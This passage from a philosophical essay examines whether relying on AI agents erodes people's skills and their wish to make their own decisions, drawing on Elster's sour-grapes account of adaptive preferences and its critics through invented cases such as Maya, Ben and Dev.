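Another is that a task feels like more effort after a period without practice. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), on students' use of generative AI, describes a possible "cognitive debt cycle" in which students who delegate get less practice, so working alone becomes harder and delegating seems more sensible the next time. They may also change their minds about what is worth the effort. The paper's findings suggest that this could happen, but the study did not observe it. Falling confidence could feed the same cycle, because someone who expects to choose badly has less reason to try.

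Companies may also design products to increase reliance, and training could increase it without anyone intending it. Developers often train an AI to produce replies that score highly on a "preference model", which rates replies according to what people tend to like. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. Picking the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that did this. The result is mildly reassuring about that model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. It doesn't show what would happen with a product whose maker rewards time spent or tasks completed.

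Most of these routes would make Maya delegate more without lowering the $20 value she places on choosing. Disuse that makes comparing funds tiring has the same effect as longer forms, and lost confidence has the same effect as a better AI. Habit could stop her from even considering whether to choose for herself. The $20 would fall only if choosing became less rewarding to her. That could happen if she enjoys choosing partly because she is good at it, since she would enjoy it less as her skill faded. This is a plausible guess, but none of the studies of skill tested it.

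### The theory of preference inversion

Ancuta Margondai and colleagues combine several of these routes into one theoretical model in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They cite other people's experiments but report none of their own, and they say the model's main concepts still need testing.

In their account, each exchange with an AI gives the person an answer but takes away a little practice. Two things wear down at different speeds. State bandwidth, as they call it, is roughly whether someone is actively weighing things up or passively taking them in. It changes over minutes or hours and recovers after a quiet break from the AI. Structural capacity is the underlying skill, which erodes over weeks to years and returns only with practice. An app that makes Ben pause before approving a payment might restore his attention, but it would not teach him to budget again.

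The model's distinctive claim is that delegation has a "surrender threshold". Up to that point, people can still manage fairly well alone. Beyond it, their unaided performance drops sharply, and they become reluctant to turn the AI off and less able to tolerate uncertainty. The model predicts that experts will reach the threshold later in their own field than outside it. The authors accept that people relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, but worry that a doctor or pilot in an emergency doesn't have time to do so. This is less of a problem for Ben, who could probably spend a few weekends relearning how to do his accounts.

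Ben has reached the last stage, preference inversion. He prefers to delegate, has lost the skill, and discounts or denies the loss. In this account, a preference for assistance is ordinary efficiency unless all three are true.

The third condition is hard to apply. Suppose Ben says, "I can't do my own accounts any more, and I don't care." He admits that he has lost the skill but not that the loss matters. If this counts as discounting the loss, applying the condition requires a judgement about how much the skill ought to matter to him, which no performance test can establish. If it doesn't count, preference inversion covers only people who are wrong about what they can do, and many contented delegators would fall outside it because they are honest about their abilities.

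The threshold is easier to test. Margondai and colleagues predict that as delegation accumulates, unaided performance will follow an S-shaped curve, holding up at first and then falling steeply. If skills merely decay, it should fall gradually and roughly in a straight line. They propose following matched groups of people with and without AI assistance and regularly having everyone do the task without AI. A strictly straight decline across the whole range of delegation would refute the threshold.

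Researchers would have to look at individuals, however, since averages can hide sudden drops. If five people each start at 90 out of 100, and a different one falls abruptly to 40 at the end of each year, the group's average falls steadily by 10 points a year, from 90 to 40, although nobody declined gradually.

Even if researchers found the threshold, they would only have learned about people's skill. The predicted reluctance to turn the AI off is closer to a change in what people want, but people who have become bad at a task have good reason not to want it back, and they could still wish they were the ones deciding.

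### Writing, calculators and AI

An old objection to such warnings is that people said much the same about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar worries about printing, calculators and search engines. Margondai and colleagues concede that these technologies redistributed mental work without causing the collapse people feared, but they give three reasons why AI could be different.

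Their first argument is that AI has a wider scope than earlier tools. Writing took over some of the work of memory and calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to judge what to do with the results, whereas an AI can take over the judging as well. This distinguishes an agent like Muse or a Dot from a calculator, but less so from human helpers, since people have long let doctors and lawyers judge for them. Still, few people could ever afford a human helper for everything, and an agent that costs $20 a month makes it possible to delegate decisions in every part of life. This wider scope is a good reason to expect more skills to fade, but it doesn't show that the wish to decide will fade too.

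They also argue that the commercial incentives behind AI are different, because nobody designed a calculator to maximise the time people spent using it. How far this applies depends on the product. A company funded by advertising gains from every extra minute of use. A company that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind each extra task and earns nothing more, though it gains if customers feel they can't cancel.

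The reply they consider most fundamental is that a personalised AI learns about its user while the user gets less practice, whereas a book never adapts to its reader. They grant that this does not apply to systems that keep no memory of their users, but they expect most commercial products to keep one. The break with the past is less complete than they suggest, since a good secretary also learns an employer's habits. An AI that knows Maya well should also choose better funds for her, which would lead her to delegate more even if she valued choosing as much as ever. A more troubling possibility is that, unlike a calculator, it might also be able to use what it has learned to change her mind.

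The historical record supports this objection less than it seems to, because people who lose an ability may also stop wanting it. Socrates may have been partly right that writing would weaken memory, since few people today can recite long poems, and few mind that they can't. But they might not mind even if they had lost something valuable, so the lack of complaints about calculators is weak evidence that calculators did no harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest asking instead whether people can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. Someone with GPS can do both, so they do not think that losing the ability to navigate by the stars disempowers that person. By this standard, losing the ability to work out what one wants from a pension could be a serious loss, while losing the ability to do long division probably is not.

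### Measuring a changed wish

There is very little direct evidence that relying on AI weakens the wish to decide. None of these studies measured how much people would give up to decide for themselves, then measured it again after they had relied on AI for a while. The closest evidence is probably the higher skip rate in the reading experiment, but giving up on a problem is different from caring less about who makes a choice. Researchers have mostly not looked for the effect, so the lack of evidence is little reason to think it doesn't exist.

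A study using Maya's pension choice could look for this effect directly. It would recruit people who had never used AI for their finances and give each of them a shortlist of funds. All the funds would pay the same guaranteed return but invest in different things, so that the choice still mattered. People could choose a fund themselves or let the AI choose and receive a guaranteed bonus. Each person would name the smallest bonus they would accept, which for Maya would be $20. The researchers would then draw a bonus at random. If it was at least the amount the person had named, the AI would choose and the person would receive the bonus drawn. Otherwise, the person would choose. Under this rule, people do best by naming their true minimum. Because the returns are guaranteed and both options take a minute, neither distrust of the AI nor doubts about one's own skill should affect the answer much.

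The researchers would next randomly assign people either to let an AI run their finances for a year or to keep running them without one, and then repeat the offer. If the typical answer in the AI group fell from $20 to $2 while the other group stayed near $20, relying on AI would have weakened the wish to choose. If both groups stayed near $20, it would not have weakened that wish, even if people delegated a lot in daily life. Asking about a choice the AI had never handled, such as where to go on holiday, would show whether the change had spread. Repeating the offer some months after the AI group went back to managing their finances alone would show whether the wish recovers.

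A year might be too short to detect what happened to Ben, who gave things up in small steps. The design also wouldn't work for Cleo, because there was never a time before the AI when anyone could have asked her.

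## Is losing the wish to decide a case of sour grapes?

An experiment with pension funds could show that people who rely on AI come to care less about deciding, but not whether anything had gone wrong with them, because people's wants often change for good reasons. The best-known account of a bad way for wants to change is by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) and, in slightly different form, in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

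In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes, gives up, and says they are sour. In La Fontaine's French version, which Elster quotes at the start of the book's title chapter, the fox calls them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine then asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

Elster calls the process adaptive preference formation, in which a person's wants unintentionally adjust to what they can get. Richard Holton notes in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book that the fable is a slightly awkward illustration, because the fox also wrongly believes the grapes are sour. If the fox had simply stopped wanting them, he would have no false belief and no unmet desire. That version is harder to criticise and closer to the position of a contented delegator.

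### The problem for utilitarianism

Many utilitarians judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster asks why people's wants should settle what is just when a lack of options may already have shaped those wants. If Dev's bank asked its customers whether they missed doing their own banking, its own policy would have helped shape their answers.

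Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people were content before it, and industry then made them richer but raised their aspirations faster than their incomes. These invented figures show the total satisfaction people would get from three ways of life, first with the wants they had before industry and then with those they had after it.

| | Life before industry | Industrial life | Industrial life with wider benefits |
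|---|---|---|---|
| With the old wants | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| With the new wants | 3 | 8 | 12 |

People in the industrial society would hate to go back, but they also long for the wider benefits they don't have, so they score 8 for satisfaction where their grandparents scored 10. An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only people's rankings, can't recommend either society, because people in each prefer the life they have. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, has to prefer the old life. Elster finds this unacceptable, because he thinks industry freed people from adaptive preferences and that a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. He argues that nobody wants to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers, and that adapting one's wants can amount to tranquillising oneself.

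The same figures in reverse illustrate a worry about delegation. People who run their own affairs and find it tiring and frustrating score 8. If they lose the wish to run them and settle into being looked after, they score 10, which a cardinal utilitarian has to count as progress.

Elster concedes that the frustration in his example might have come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could discount, and he does not close this gap in his argument. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, objects that the figures require people before industrialisation to have had views about a society they had never seen. Cleo may be no better able to judge a life spent making her own decisions.

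### How sour grapes differs from other changes of mind

Wants often change with circumstances, and most such changes are harmless. Elster therefore separates adaptive preferences from several things that resemble them.

One of these is learning. If a farm labourer doesn't want to move to the city but moves anyway and comes to like it, he may have found out what city life is like, or he may have got used to it and resigned himself. Elster distinguishes these by imagining that the labourer is sent back. If he has learned something, he should still prefer the city. If he has only adapted, he will soon prefer the countryside again. The test is imperfect because an addiction can also be irreversible, though an addict need not have learned anything about the alternatives. If Ben spent six months without his AI and found that he liked managing his money again, his earlier indifference would look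 like adaptation. If he longed to have the AI back the whole time, he might have learned that bookkeeping is dull, or he might be addicted to using it.

Precommitment means deliberately limiting one's own options to serve a wish one already has, whereas in sour grapes the limits produce the wish. Elster mentions couples who marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. He adds that precommitment can turn into sour grapes if a couple eventually wants to stay together only because leaving has become so hard.

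Wishful thinking changes people's beliefs about their situation, not how much they value it. A man who is denied a promotion and decides that his superiors fear his ability has misread the facts. If he decides that the job wasn't worth having, he has changed his preferences. Elster also sets aside manipulation, in which other people deliberately shape what someone wants.

The most important contrast here is with character planning, Elster's term for deliberately shaping one's wants to fit one's circumstances. The man who missed the promotion might notice that he is miserable, understand why, and set about learning to enjoy the free time his lesser job leaves him. He would be acting on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Stoics and Buddhists recommend doing this systematically. In sour grapes, by contrast, a drive to escape frustration changes the person's wants without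 their awareness. Elster thinks character planning can make people happier without reducing their autonomy, though in the preface to *Sour Grapes* he warns that there are limits to how far anyone can master their own soul.

### Signs of adaptation

We can't observe a preference forming, so Elster offers some outward signs of how it formed. Adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what is out of reach, whereas character planning aims to raise their opinion of what they can have. Suppose Dev once rated doing his own banking at 8 and having an AI do it at 5. He could come to prefer the AI by lowering his rating of doing it himself to 3, or by learning to appreciate the AI until he rated it 10. The second change would leave him better off, because he would enjoy what he has at 10 instead of 5. Dev's actual remark that he never liked all that paperwork sounds more like the first change.

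Adaptation also tends to overshoot. People may end up wanting less than they could get, or despising what they lost more than they need to in order to accept the loss. Dev would be overshooting if he came to think that anyone who wants to look after their own money is a fool.

Both signs are hard to use. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, so it can't easily express whether someone has marked one option down or the other up. In Dev's case, adding 5 to scores of 3 and 5 gives 8 and 10, which represent the same preference in that theory. Mongin also notes that nobody has tested the claim about overshooting, and that people often mix the two processes, as when a soldier asks to go to the front partly hoping it will make him braver.

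Elster has a more practical test, which he calls the freedom to do otherwise. If someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity can't have produced the want. Ana passes because she can take her affairs back whenever she likes, but Dev doesn't, since the banks would refuse him. His preference may still not be adaptive, because a person can sincerely like what they are forced to do, but the test can't rule it out. Elster allows for weaker evidence in such cases. If Dev still wanted plenty of other things he couldn't have, that would suggest he doesn't generally adjust his wants to fit his options.

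Whether Ben passes this test depends on what "free" means, a question Elster deliberately leaves aside. Nobody would stop Ben from closing his account with the AI company. If that makes him free, he passes and his preference isn't sour grapes. If freedom also requires being able to manage his own affairs afterwards, he doesn't pass until he has relearned how.

Elster tentatively adds the condition that when options disappear, a person may become indifferent between two things but shouldn't reverse a firm preference between them. For example, a fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to reverse that preference when he gives up on grapes. Mongin observes that the Industrial Revolution violates this condition. People firmly preferred the old life before it and the new life after it, yet Elster describes the change as a gain in autonomy. The condition also seems too strict for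 delegation. Even if Dev had deliberately chosen to accept the situation with the banks, the condition would allow him to become indifferent between doing his own banking and having the AI do it, but not to prefer having the AI do it.

### The missing definition

These signs are supposed to separate autonomous wants from the rest, but Elster says he can't define an autonomous want. He can list many processes that make wants less autonomous, but he isn't confident that a want which avoids all of them is autonomous. In the book, he treats autonomous wants as those left after removing the ones such processes have shaped.

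Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster's account is circular. Adaptive preferences are supposed to be bad because they aren't autonomous, but autonomy is defined only as what remains once adaptive preferences and similar things are gone. Anyone who didn't already think adaptation was bad would not learn why it is. The theory is also hard to extend to new cases, because Elster has no principle for deciding whether, for example, years of relying on a capable assistant should count as a suspect process.

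Without such a principle, it is also unclear why character planning is better than sour grapes, since in both a person's wants change to suit their limits. Colburn finds three possible answers in Elster's writing and rejects them all.

Character planning has causes, just as the fox's adaptation does, so causation can't be what separates the two. In some passages, Elster describes adaptation as purely causal and character planning as something a person engineers. But when a Stoic trains herself not to want wealth, her decision and her exercises cause the change.

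Elster also stresses that adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. This is more plausible, but if an unconscious origin were enough to make a want a threat to autonomy, far too many wants would qualify. People rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and most preferences probably form without anyone planning them.

The remaining proposal is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order preferences shape planned ones. Colburn replies with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wishes she had no such disobedient desires, and this higher-order wish gradually suppresses her reluctance. The proposal counts this as planning her character. Yet the higher-order wish may itself be sour grapes, a response to living in a society that offers independent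 women very little, so higher-order preferences, like any others, need to have formed in an acceptable way.

Luc Bovens proposes a different test in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992). He argues that only character planning leaves a person with preferences that fit together. Dev says he never liked paperwork or choosing. If he still spends happy evenings comparing tents and keeping detailed records for his cycling club, his view of banking doesn't fit the rest of his tastes. Colburn does not pursue this approach, because he agrees with critics that it concentrates on what people prefer and misses some important kinds of adaptation.

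### Covert influence

Colburn's own answer begins with the definition that Elster lacked. Autonomy, he proposes, consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself requires two things:

- **Endorsement:** if the person reflected on what to pursue in life, they would judge the things they pursue to be valuable. They need not actually have reflected. Colburn imagines a talented geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever formally weighing it against music. She still endorses her choice if she would stand by it when asked.
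- **Independence:** that reflection is, or would be, free from influences that stop the decision from being the person's own.

The independence condition is vague, so Colburn adds a more precise requirement, that the person's commitments must not result from covert influence. An influence is covert when it explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience start to want some. They think they want it because it is delicious. If someone tells them about the pictures, they may decide that they would like some anyway, and then they have a reason of their own. Or they may disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden pictures no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

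The fox fits this pattern. He thinks he is turning the grapes down because they are sour, and he couldn't go on thinking so if he realised that his only reason was that he couldn't reach them. Hunger doesn't fit, since people who understand why they are hungry stay hungry. Character planning doesn't either, because the planner knows from the start what she is doing. Colburn can therefore explain what was right in Elster's remark about things happening behind a person's back, since the fox has to be unaware of the explanation for it to hold.

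He claims only that covert influence is enough to destroy independence, not that its absence guarantees independence. He also doesn't expect to persuade people who understand autonomy differently or don't think it's important.

### Ana and Dev

Ana comes closest to being a character planner. She decided where she wanted to spend her attention, and if she has lost interest in the rest, she did so knowingly. If asked why she lets an AI run most of her life, she would give the same explanation as a well-informed observer. She meets the endorsement condition, and nothing in her history suggests covert influence.

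Dev also meets the endorsement condition, as long as he means what he says now, but he has difficulty with independence. He says he is content because he never liked the paperwork, while an observer would say it is because the banks took it away. He did the paperwork for years when he could have handed it over, which is some evidence against his explanation. If he realized that he had started to despise it only because the banks took it away, he could hardly go on despising it for that reason. Still, he may be right about his past. Elster makes a similar point about wishful thinking when he says that a belief can be true, and even well founded, even if the person would have held it anyway.

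Dev could also have reached the same contentment more openly. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) distinguishes the fox's mistake from what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which someone stops wanting a thing because wanting it in vain was making them unhappy. The fox goes further and concludes that the grapes aren't worth having. A more candid Dev might say, "I was wearing myself out over something the banks will never give back, so I've let it go." He could know that this was why his preference changed and still be content. Breakey would regard the new preference as rational and, in an important sense, Dev's own, which is roughly the answer La Fontaine's question invites.

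Breakey adds a limit that bears on Elster's original question. Dev gave up the wish because of his particular situation, which gives nobody else a reason to do the same. Other people should respect his preference when they deal with him, but it is a poor guide to what opportunities everyone should have. The banks can't use his peace of mind to justify shutting out other customers.

Cleo does not fit the fable well, because the fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, while she may never have wanted to run her own life. She would endorse her arrangement, but whether she decided its value for herself depends more on her upbringing than on any option she lost.

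### Ben's reasons

Can Ben say "I prefer this because I can no longer do it myself" and go on preferring it?

It seems that Ben can recognise why he delegates and still want to. Doing his own accounts would take several weekends of relearning, and he would still do them worse than the AI. Those are ordinary reasons, and they still apply once he notices them. A man who has forgotten his school French and hires a translator is in the same position. So if Ben's lost skill explains why he delegates, the explanation isn't covert. Habit doesn't change this, because by Colburn's standard a habit that merely escapes attention is no worse than hunger. Ben may have stopped noticing that his insurance renewal involves a decision, but when someone points it out, he can agree and leave the arrangement as it is.

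The order of events also counts against calling Ben's preference sour grapes. Dev changed his mind after he lost his options, whereas Ben preferred to delegate while he could still do everything himself, and he lost the ability because he delegated. In this respect he resembles the couple who marry, though he never meant to limit himself. But the couple's story also showed that a restriction can come to sustain the preference that created it. Perhaps Ben first delegated because the AI was convenient and now does so because he can't manage without it. One way to find out would be to imagine that his old skills came back overnight. If he would still hand everything over, his preference doesn't depend on his inability.

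His belief that he has lost nothing is more suspect. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) describes the error he may be making. Suppose a driver ranks fuel efficiency above a handsome interior because she has a long commute, and then finds that she can't buy the efficient car. She may sensibly buy the one with the handsome interior, but she has no reason to decide that fuel efficiency matters less than she thought, because her commute is as long as ever. Similarly, Ben's inability to do his accounts is a good reason to let the AI do them, but not a reason to think that understanding his finances was never worth much. If he once valued that understanding because it let him notice mistakes and plan for a bad year, he still has reason to value it, because mistakes and bad years are still possible.

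So Ben may hold a sound preference alongside a sour-grapes belief. Suppose he thinks budgeting was never worth knowing only because it would hurt to admit that he has given up something valuable. He couldn't accept that explanation and still hold the belief for the same reason, but he might have a better one. Perhaps he never cared much for money matters, or has looked back and decided that the time he gained was worth more than the skill. Then he could acknowledge his whole history without changing his mind.

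Telling Ben how he came to feel as he does, to see whether he changes his mind, is a weaker test than it seems. In the cinema case, someone who still wants ice cream after hearing about the pictures has found a new reason for wanting it, which doesn't show that the original desire was free of covert influence. Ben may also have found a new reason if he stands by his arrangement after hearing his history. But then it is hard to see what objection remains to the preference he has now.

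Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, makes the related objection that Colburn never shows that anything is wrong with a preference that has a covert origin. The cause of a preference is distinct from its justification, and the cause that first produced it may differ from the one that keeps it going. Even if the hidden pictures produced the wish for ice cream, the taste may be a good reason to buy some. According to Breakey, Bruckner had earlier proposed that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. Bruckner now says that the person should examine both the content of the preference and how it was formed. Ben has to consider the lost skill, the small steps and the company that sold him the agent, as well as the pleasant result. If he would then disown his preference, his present contentment counts for much less.

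That leaves open how well Ben could carry out such an examination, particularly if he asked the AI to help him with it.

### How much of the worry the fable covers

Anyone who wanted to overrule Ben needed a reason that didn't apply to Ana. The sour-grapes model provides such a reason for Dev, whose contentment may depend on his not seeing where it came from. In Ben's case, the model casts doubt only on his claim to have lost nothing, not on his decision to keep delegating. If he can honestly describe what he has given up, it doesn't cast doubt on the claim either.

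Most people who use agents such as Muse or Dots are not in Dev's position either. They could still book the flight or dispute the bill themselves, but they delegate because the new option is good. Elster thinks adaptation is more likely when people have few options, although he is also suspicious when the best thing available to someone is also the best thing they can imagine. A contented delegator may well fit that description, but so does anyone whose life is going well. Whether a larger set of options can itself produce adaptive preferences is a separate question. If more banks, employers and public offices stopped dealing with people who don't have an agent, the fable would describe more people, who would have Dev's reason to complain but would be learning not to.

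Dale Dorsey raises a deeper objection in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), arguing that if adaptive preferences are a problem, something other than the fact of adaptation makes them one. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* offers a partial reply, since the driver who changes her mind about fuel efficiency has made an error, and the missing car led her into it. But an error in reaching a preference doesn't show that the person is worse off for having it. Dev may have deceived himself about paperwork that was never worth his time, while Ana may have knowingly given up something that was worth hers.

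## Is adapting to convenience like adapting to deprivation?

The fox lost his chance at the grapes, but someone who subscribes to an AI agent has usually gained something. This suggests a quick way to show that most contented delegators don't have adaptive preferences. Cholbi (2018), in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, quotes a rough definition by the philosopher Rosa Terlazzo: people with limited options can come to prefer things among those options that they would not otherwise prefer. An argument based on this definition goes as follows:

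1. A preference is adaptive only if the person came to hold it because their options were limited.
2. AI gives people more options than they had before.
3. So people who are content to delegate to AI do not have adaptive preferences.

The argument works for Ana. Before AI she had to run her own affairs, and now she can either do that or have an AI do it. But the argument works for everyone only if AI leaves people's old options as they were, and having more options in total doesn't guarantee that. A village that gains three supermarkets and loses its only butcher has more shops, but the butcher's customers have lost an option they used.

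### How the old way closes

A job search shows how this could happen. Suppose Dev sends five applications a week, and each vacancy attracts 50 equally good applications. Each application has a 1-in-50 chance, so his search takes about ten weeks on average. An agent that sends 50 applications a week would cut the search to about a week, if few other people had one. Once nearly everyone has an agent, applicants send ten times as many applications for the same jobs, and each vacancy attracts 500.

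| | Average search by hand | Average search with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an agent | 10 weeks | – |
| A few people have agents | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| Nearly everyone has an agent | 100 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Employers accept applications only from agents | Never succeeds | 10 weeks |

When the first few people get agents, AI adds an option and takes nothing away. By the time nearly everyone has one, Dev can still send his five letters a week, so a list of his options would look the same as before, but he can no longer expect those letters to get him a job in ten weeks. People with agents wait ten weeks, as long as they did when nobody had an agent. Nobody intended this. Each applicant who switched had a good reason to, but each switch made applications people wrote themselves slightly less useful for everyone else. Employers with 500 applications for every post then have a reason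 to insist on a standard format that only agents produce. If they do, Dev loses the option of applying with his own letters.

So the step at which Dev's options shrink depends on how one describes them. If the option is "send an application by hand", he keeps it until employers refuse to read such applications. If it is "find a job by hand in a reasonable time", he loses it once most of his rivals have agents. The second description seems better, since people write applications to get jobs.

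Even so, *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) gives a reason not to call Dev's switch adaptive at that stage. A fox who could reach the grapes only by exhausting himself may sensibly give up on them and still think they are sweet. Maya did much the same when she delegated for $50 without valuing the choice any less. For Enoch, a preference is adaptive only if it is about the very thing that is out of reach, so the fox has adapted only if he convinces himself that he wouldn't want the grapes even if he could have them.

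Dev can apply this test to himself. Faced with a hundred weeks by hand or ten with an agent, he gets an agent. If he would still choose ten weeks by hand over ten with an agent, he hasn't adapted and is only responding to how much longer the work now takes by hand. If he has come to prefer the agent even when both take ten weeks, and only because the old route closed, he has adapted. Enoch holds that responding to a worse alternative isn't adaptation, even when other people have unjustly made it worse. A woman who stays in a polygamous community because she would lose too much by leaving may be making the best choice she has, and her preference need not be adaptive.

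However, it is not always clear whether an option is very difficult or unavailable. Someone with savings can spend a hundred weeks pursuing it, but someone whose rent is due next month can't.

A person can lose an option through disuse, whatever everyone else does. Someone who got an agent early and hasn't written an application for ten years might write a bad one if employers invited her to do it herself again. Cholbi borrows the philosopher Philippe van Parijs's idea of "real freedom", which requires both the absence of interference and the capacities and resources to carry out a choice. By that standard the applicant has lost the option, though nobody took it from her. But like Ben, she preferred to delegate before she lost the skill, so the loss doesn't explain how she came to prefer it.

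The claim that AI adds options is therefore true of people who adopt agents early but may be false of those who adopt them late. It applies to someone who began delegating when a job search by hand still took ten weeks, but not to someone who gave in after employers had stopped reading letters, even if both are now equally content.

Falling outside the argument doesn't prove there is a problem, either. Cholbi points out that when a favourite coffee shop closes, it is sensible to stop yearning for it. People should distrust a preference only when something more is wrong.

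### Wants that change amid plenty

Limited options are also probably not the only thing that can distort what people want. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) cites estimates that social media recommendation systems steer around 14 billion hours of human attention a day. People who meant to watch one cat video end up watching for half an hour, even though their other pastimes are still available. The speech raises the possibility of the same thing happening in every area of life, as people consult chatbots about all of it.

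*Universalizing Adaptive Preferences*, an undergraduate thesis by Zupancic (2021), includes such cases by reversing the fable. Her fox doesn't much like grapes but eats them because they are within easy reach. Some delegation is like this, such as letting an agent plan every weekend because it has already offered to. But Zupancic counts a preference as adaptive if a society's shared images and stories have unconsciously shaped it, which is true of nearly every preference. Her definition therefore can't explain why Ben's contentment should be more suspect than Ana's.

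Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about poor and oppressed women and the institutions that try to help them, has a narrower account. Under her definition, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and we believe they might be persuaded to change it if they scrutinised it and experienced better conditions. The person may be rational, fully understand their situation, and never have belittled the things they can't have. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims.

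Comfortable surroundings could count as unfavourable. A town built around cars is convenient, but its residents may get too little exercise. Similarly, a home where an AI agent settles everything before anybody has thought about it may be a poor place for people to find out what they want. Ben might also change his mind if he spent some time running his own life with good support.

It is harder to show that Ben's preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing. Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can agree on it. Enoch discusses an example, originally from her reports, in which women go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. Any reasonable idea of flourishing rules that out. But Ben eats well, sleeps well and sees his friends. A minimal standard probably won't include doing one's own accounts, and a standard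 that required people to make most of their own decisions would no longer be minimal, since many monks and some happily married people would fail it. Khader's account would apply more naturally to someone who had delegated so much that they could no longer notice being cheated or get out of a bad situation.

Khader also describes mistakes that outsiders make when they look for adaptive preferences, all of which are easy to make about delegators. One is to assume that a person who is only making the best of a bad situation has chosen what they want all things considered. An observer makes this mistake if they see Dev use an agent to apply for jobs and infer that he likes agents. Another is to overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on someone. A father with two jobs who lets an AI handle his money so that he can see his children in the evening may care about his money as much as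 anyone. Outsiders also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation, as Cleo's grandparents might if they visited her.

The reviewer likes this list but objects to part of the theory. Khader allows that a preference can be both adaptive and rational, in which case helpers should change the conditions and leave the preference alone. The reviewer asks why such a preference should count as adaptive, when it looks like an ordinary choice made in bad conditions. The objection seems right about Dev while he still resents the banks. If his use of an agent is a reasonable response to what the banks have done, the thing to change is their policy.

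### Injustice and profit

Enoch doesn't think adaptation by itself makes a preference less autonomous. He thinks injustice is one important thing that does. If conditions that violate a person's own rights have shaped a preference in the appropriate way, someone who acts on it isn't living by commitments that are truly their own. The woman who goes hungry may fully endorse doing so, with no inner conflict, but Enoch takes this as a possible sign of how deep the oppression goes.

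The fox in Aesop's fable has suffered no injustice, since the grapes were too high for him to reach. Enoch imagines a version in which the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs a story. If the fox then stops wanting them, his new preference lacks autonomy.

On Enoch's account, a preference for a comfortable life can still fail to be autonomous, because he denies that a preference's content settles whether it is autonomous. He imagines someone who wants something bad until other people use unjust means to make them want something better. The new preference still isn't fully the person's own. Likewise, if an AI company wrongfully manipulated Ben into delegating, it would have compromised the autonomy of his preference even if he ended up richer and calmer.

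If nobody has wronged Ben, Enoch's account gives little reason to worry about him. Enoch considers a person who has learned through poverty to settle for very little. That person's autonomy may lack nothing if the poverty was not an injustice and they have no inner conflict about settling. Ben has settled for much more than this person has. Enoch does allow for other defects, such as false beliefs, so there could still be a problem if Ben is wrong to say he has lost nothing.

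Dev's case depends on what banks and employers owe people. If customers are entitled to deal with their bank in person, the banks have done to Dev what Aesop did to the fox. Otherwise, the banks have merely changed how they do business, and Dev is like the ordinary fox. Enoch accepts that his account depends on a theory of justice, and says that clear examples of injustice are often enough. But it is far from clear whether people have a right to deal with their bank in person.

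A company profits from both Ben's dependence and Ana's subscription, though some critics of AI agents would say that its profit from his dependence is the crucial difference between them. Profit is not an injustice, and a baker, for example, profits from people's liking for bread. On Enoch's account, the company would have to violate something it owed Ben, and the violation would have to shape his preference in the right way. He illustrates the second requirement with a kidnapper who locks someone in a room for years with little in it but a piano. The victim comes to love playing the piano and continues after being released. The kidnapping led to this love, but it doesn't seem to make the love any less the victim's own.

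Suppose that Ben's company has secretly overcharged him for years. The overcharging wrongs him but has nothing to do with why he likes delegating, so this resembles the piano case. Suppose instead that the company hid the monthly statements it had promised to show him, because customers who read them tended to take tasks back. Then the wrong is part of the reason he is content. Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so the worse the wrong was and the more it shaped Ben's preference, the less autonomous that preference would be. Enoch also thinks that people can later make such a preference their own. Ben might do so if he learned that the statements had been hidden, understood how their absence had affected him, and still wanted to keep the agent.

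For Khader, a company's profit from its customers' dependence would at most be a reason to look closely at the conditions it creates. A company that earns more when its customers can't manage alone has little incentive to help them stay capable.

Under both theories, something can be wrong with a preference even if people formed it amid plenty. Showing that AI has added options is therefore not enough to show that the preference is sound. The same conclusion follows from Dorsey's argument in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*.

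### The desire to work

People who are content to delegate can reply that their critics' own wish for agency may be an adaptive preference. They could model this reply on Cholbi's argument that, in a future with far fewer jobs, governments should give people's desire to work less weight than most other desires because it is an adaptive preference.

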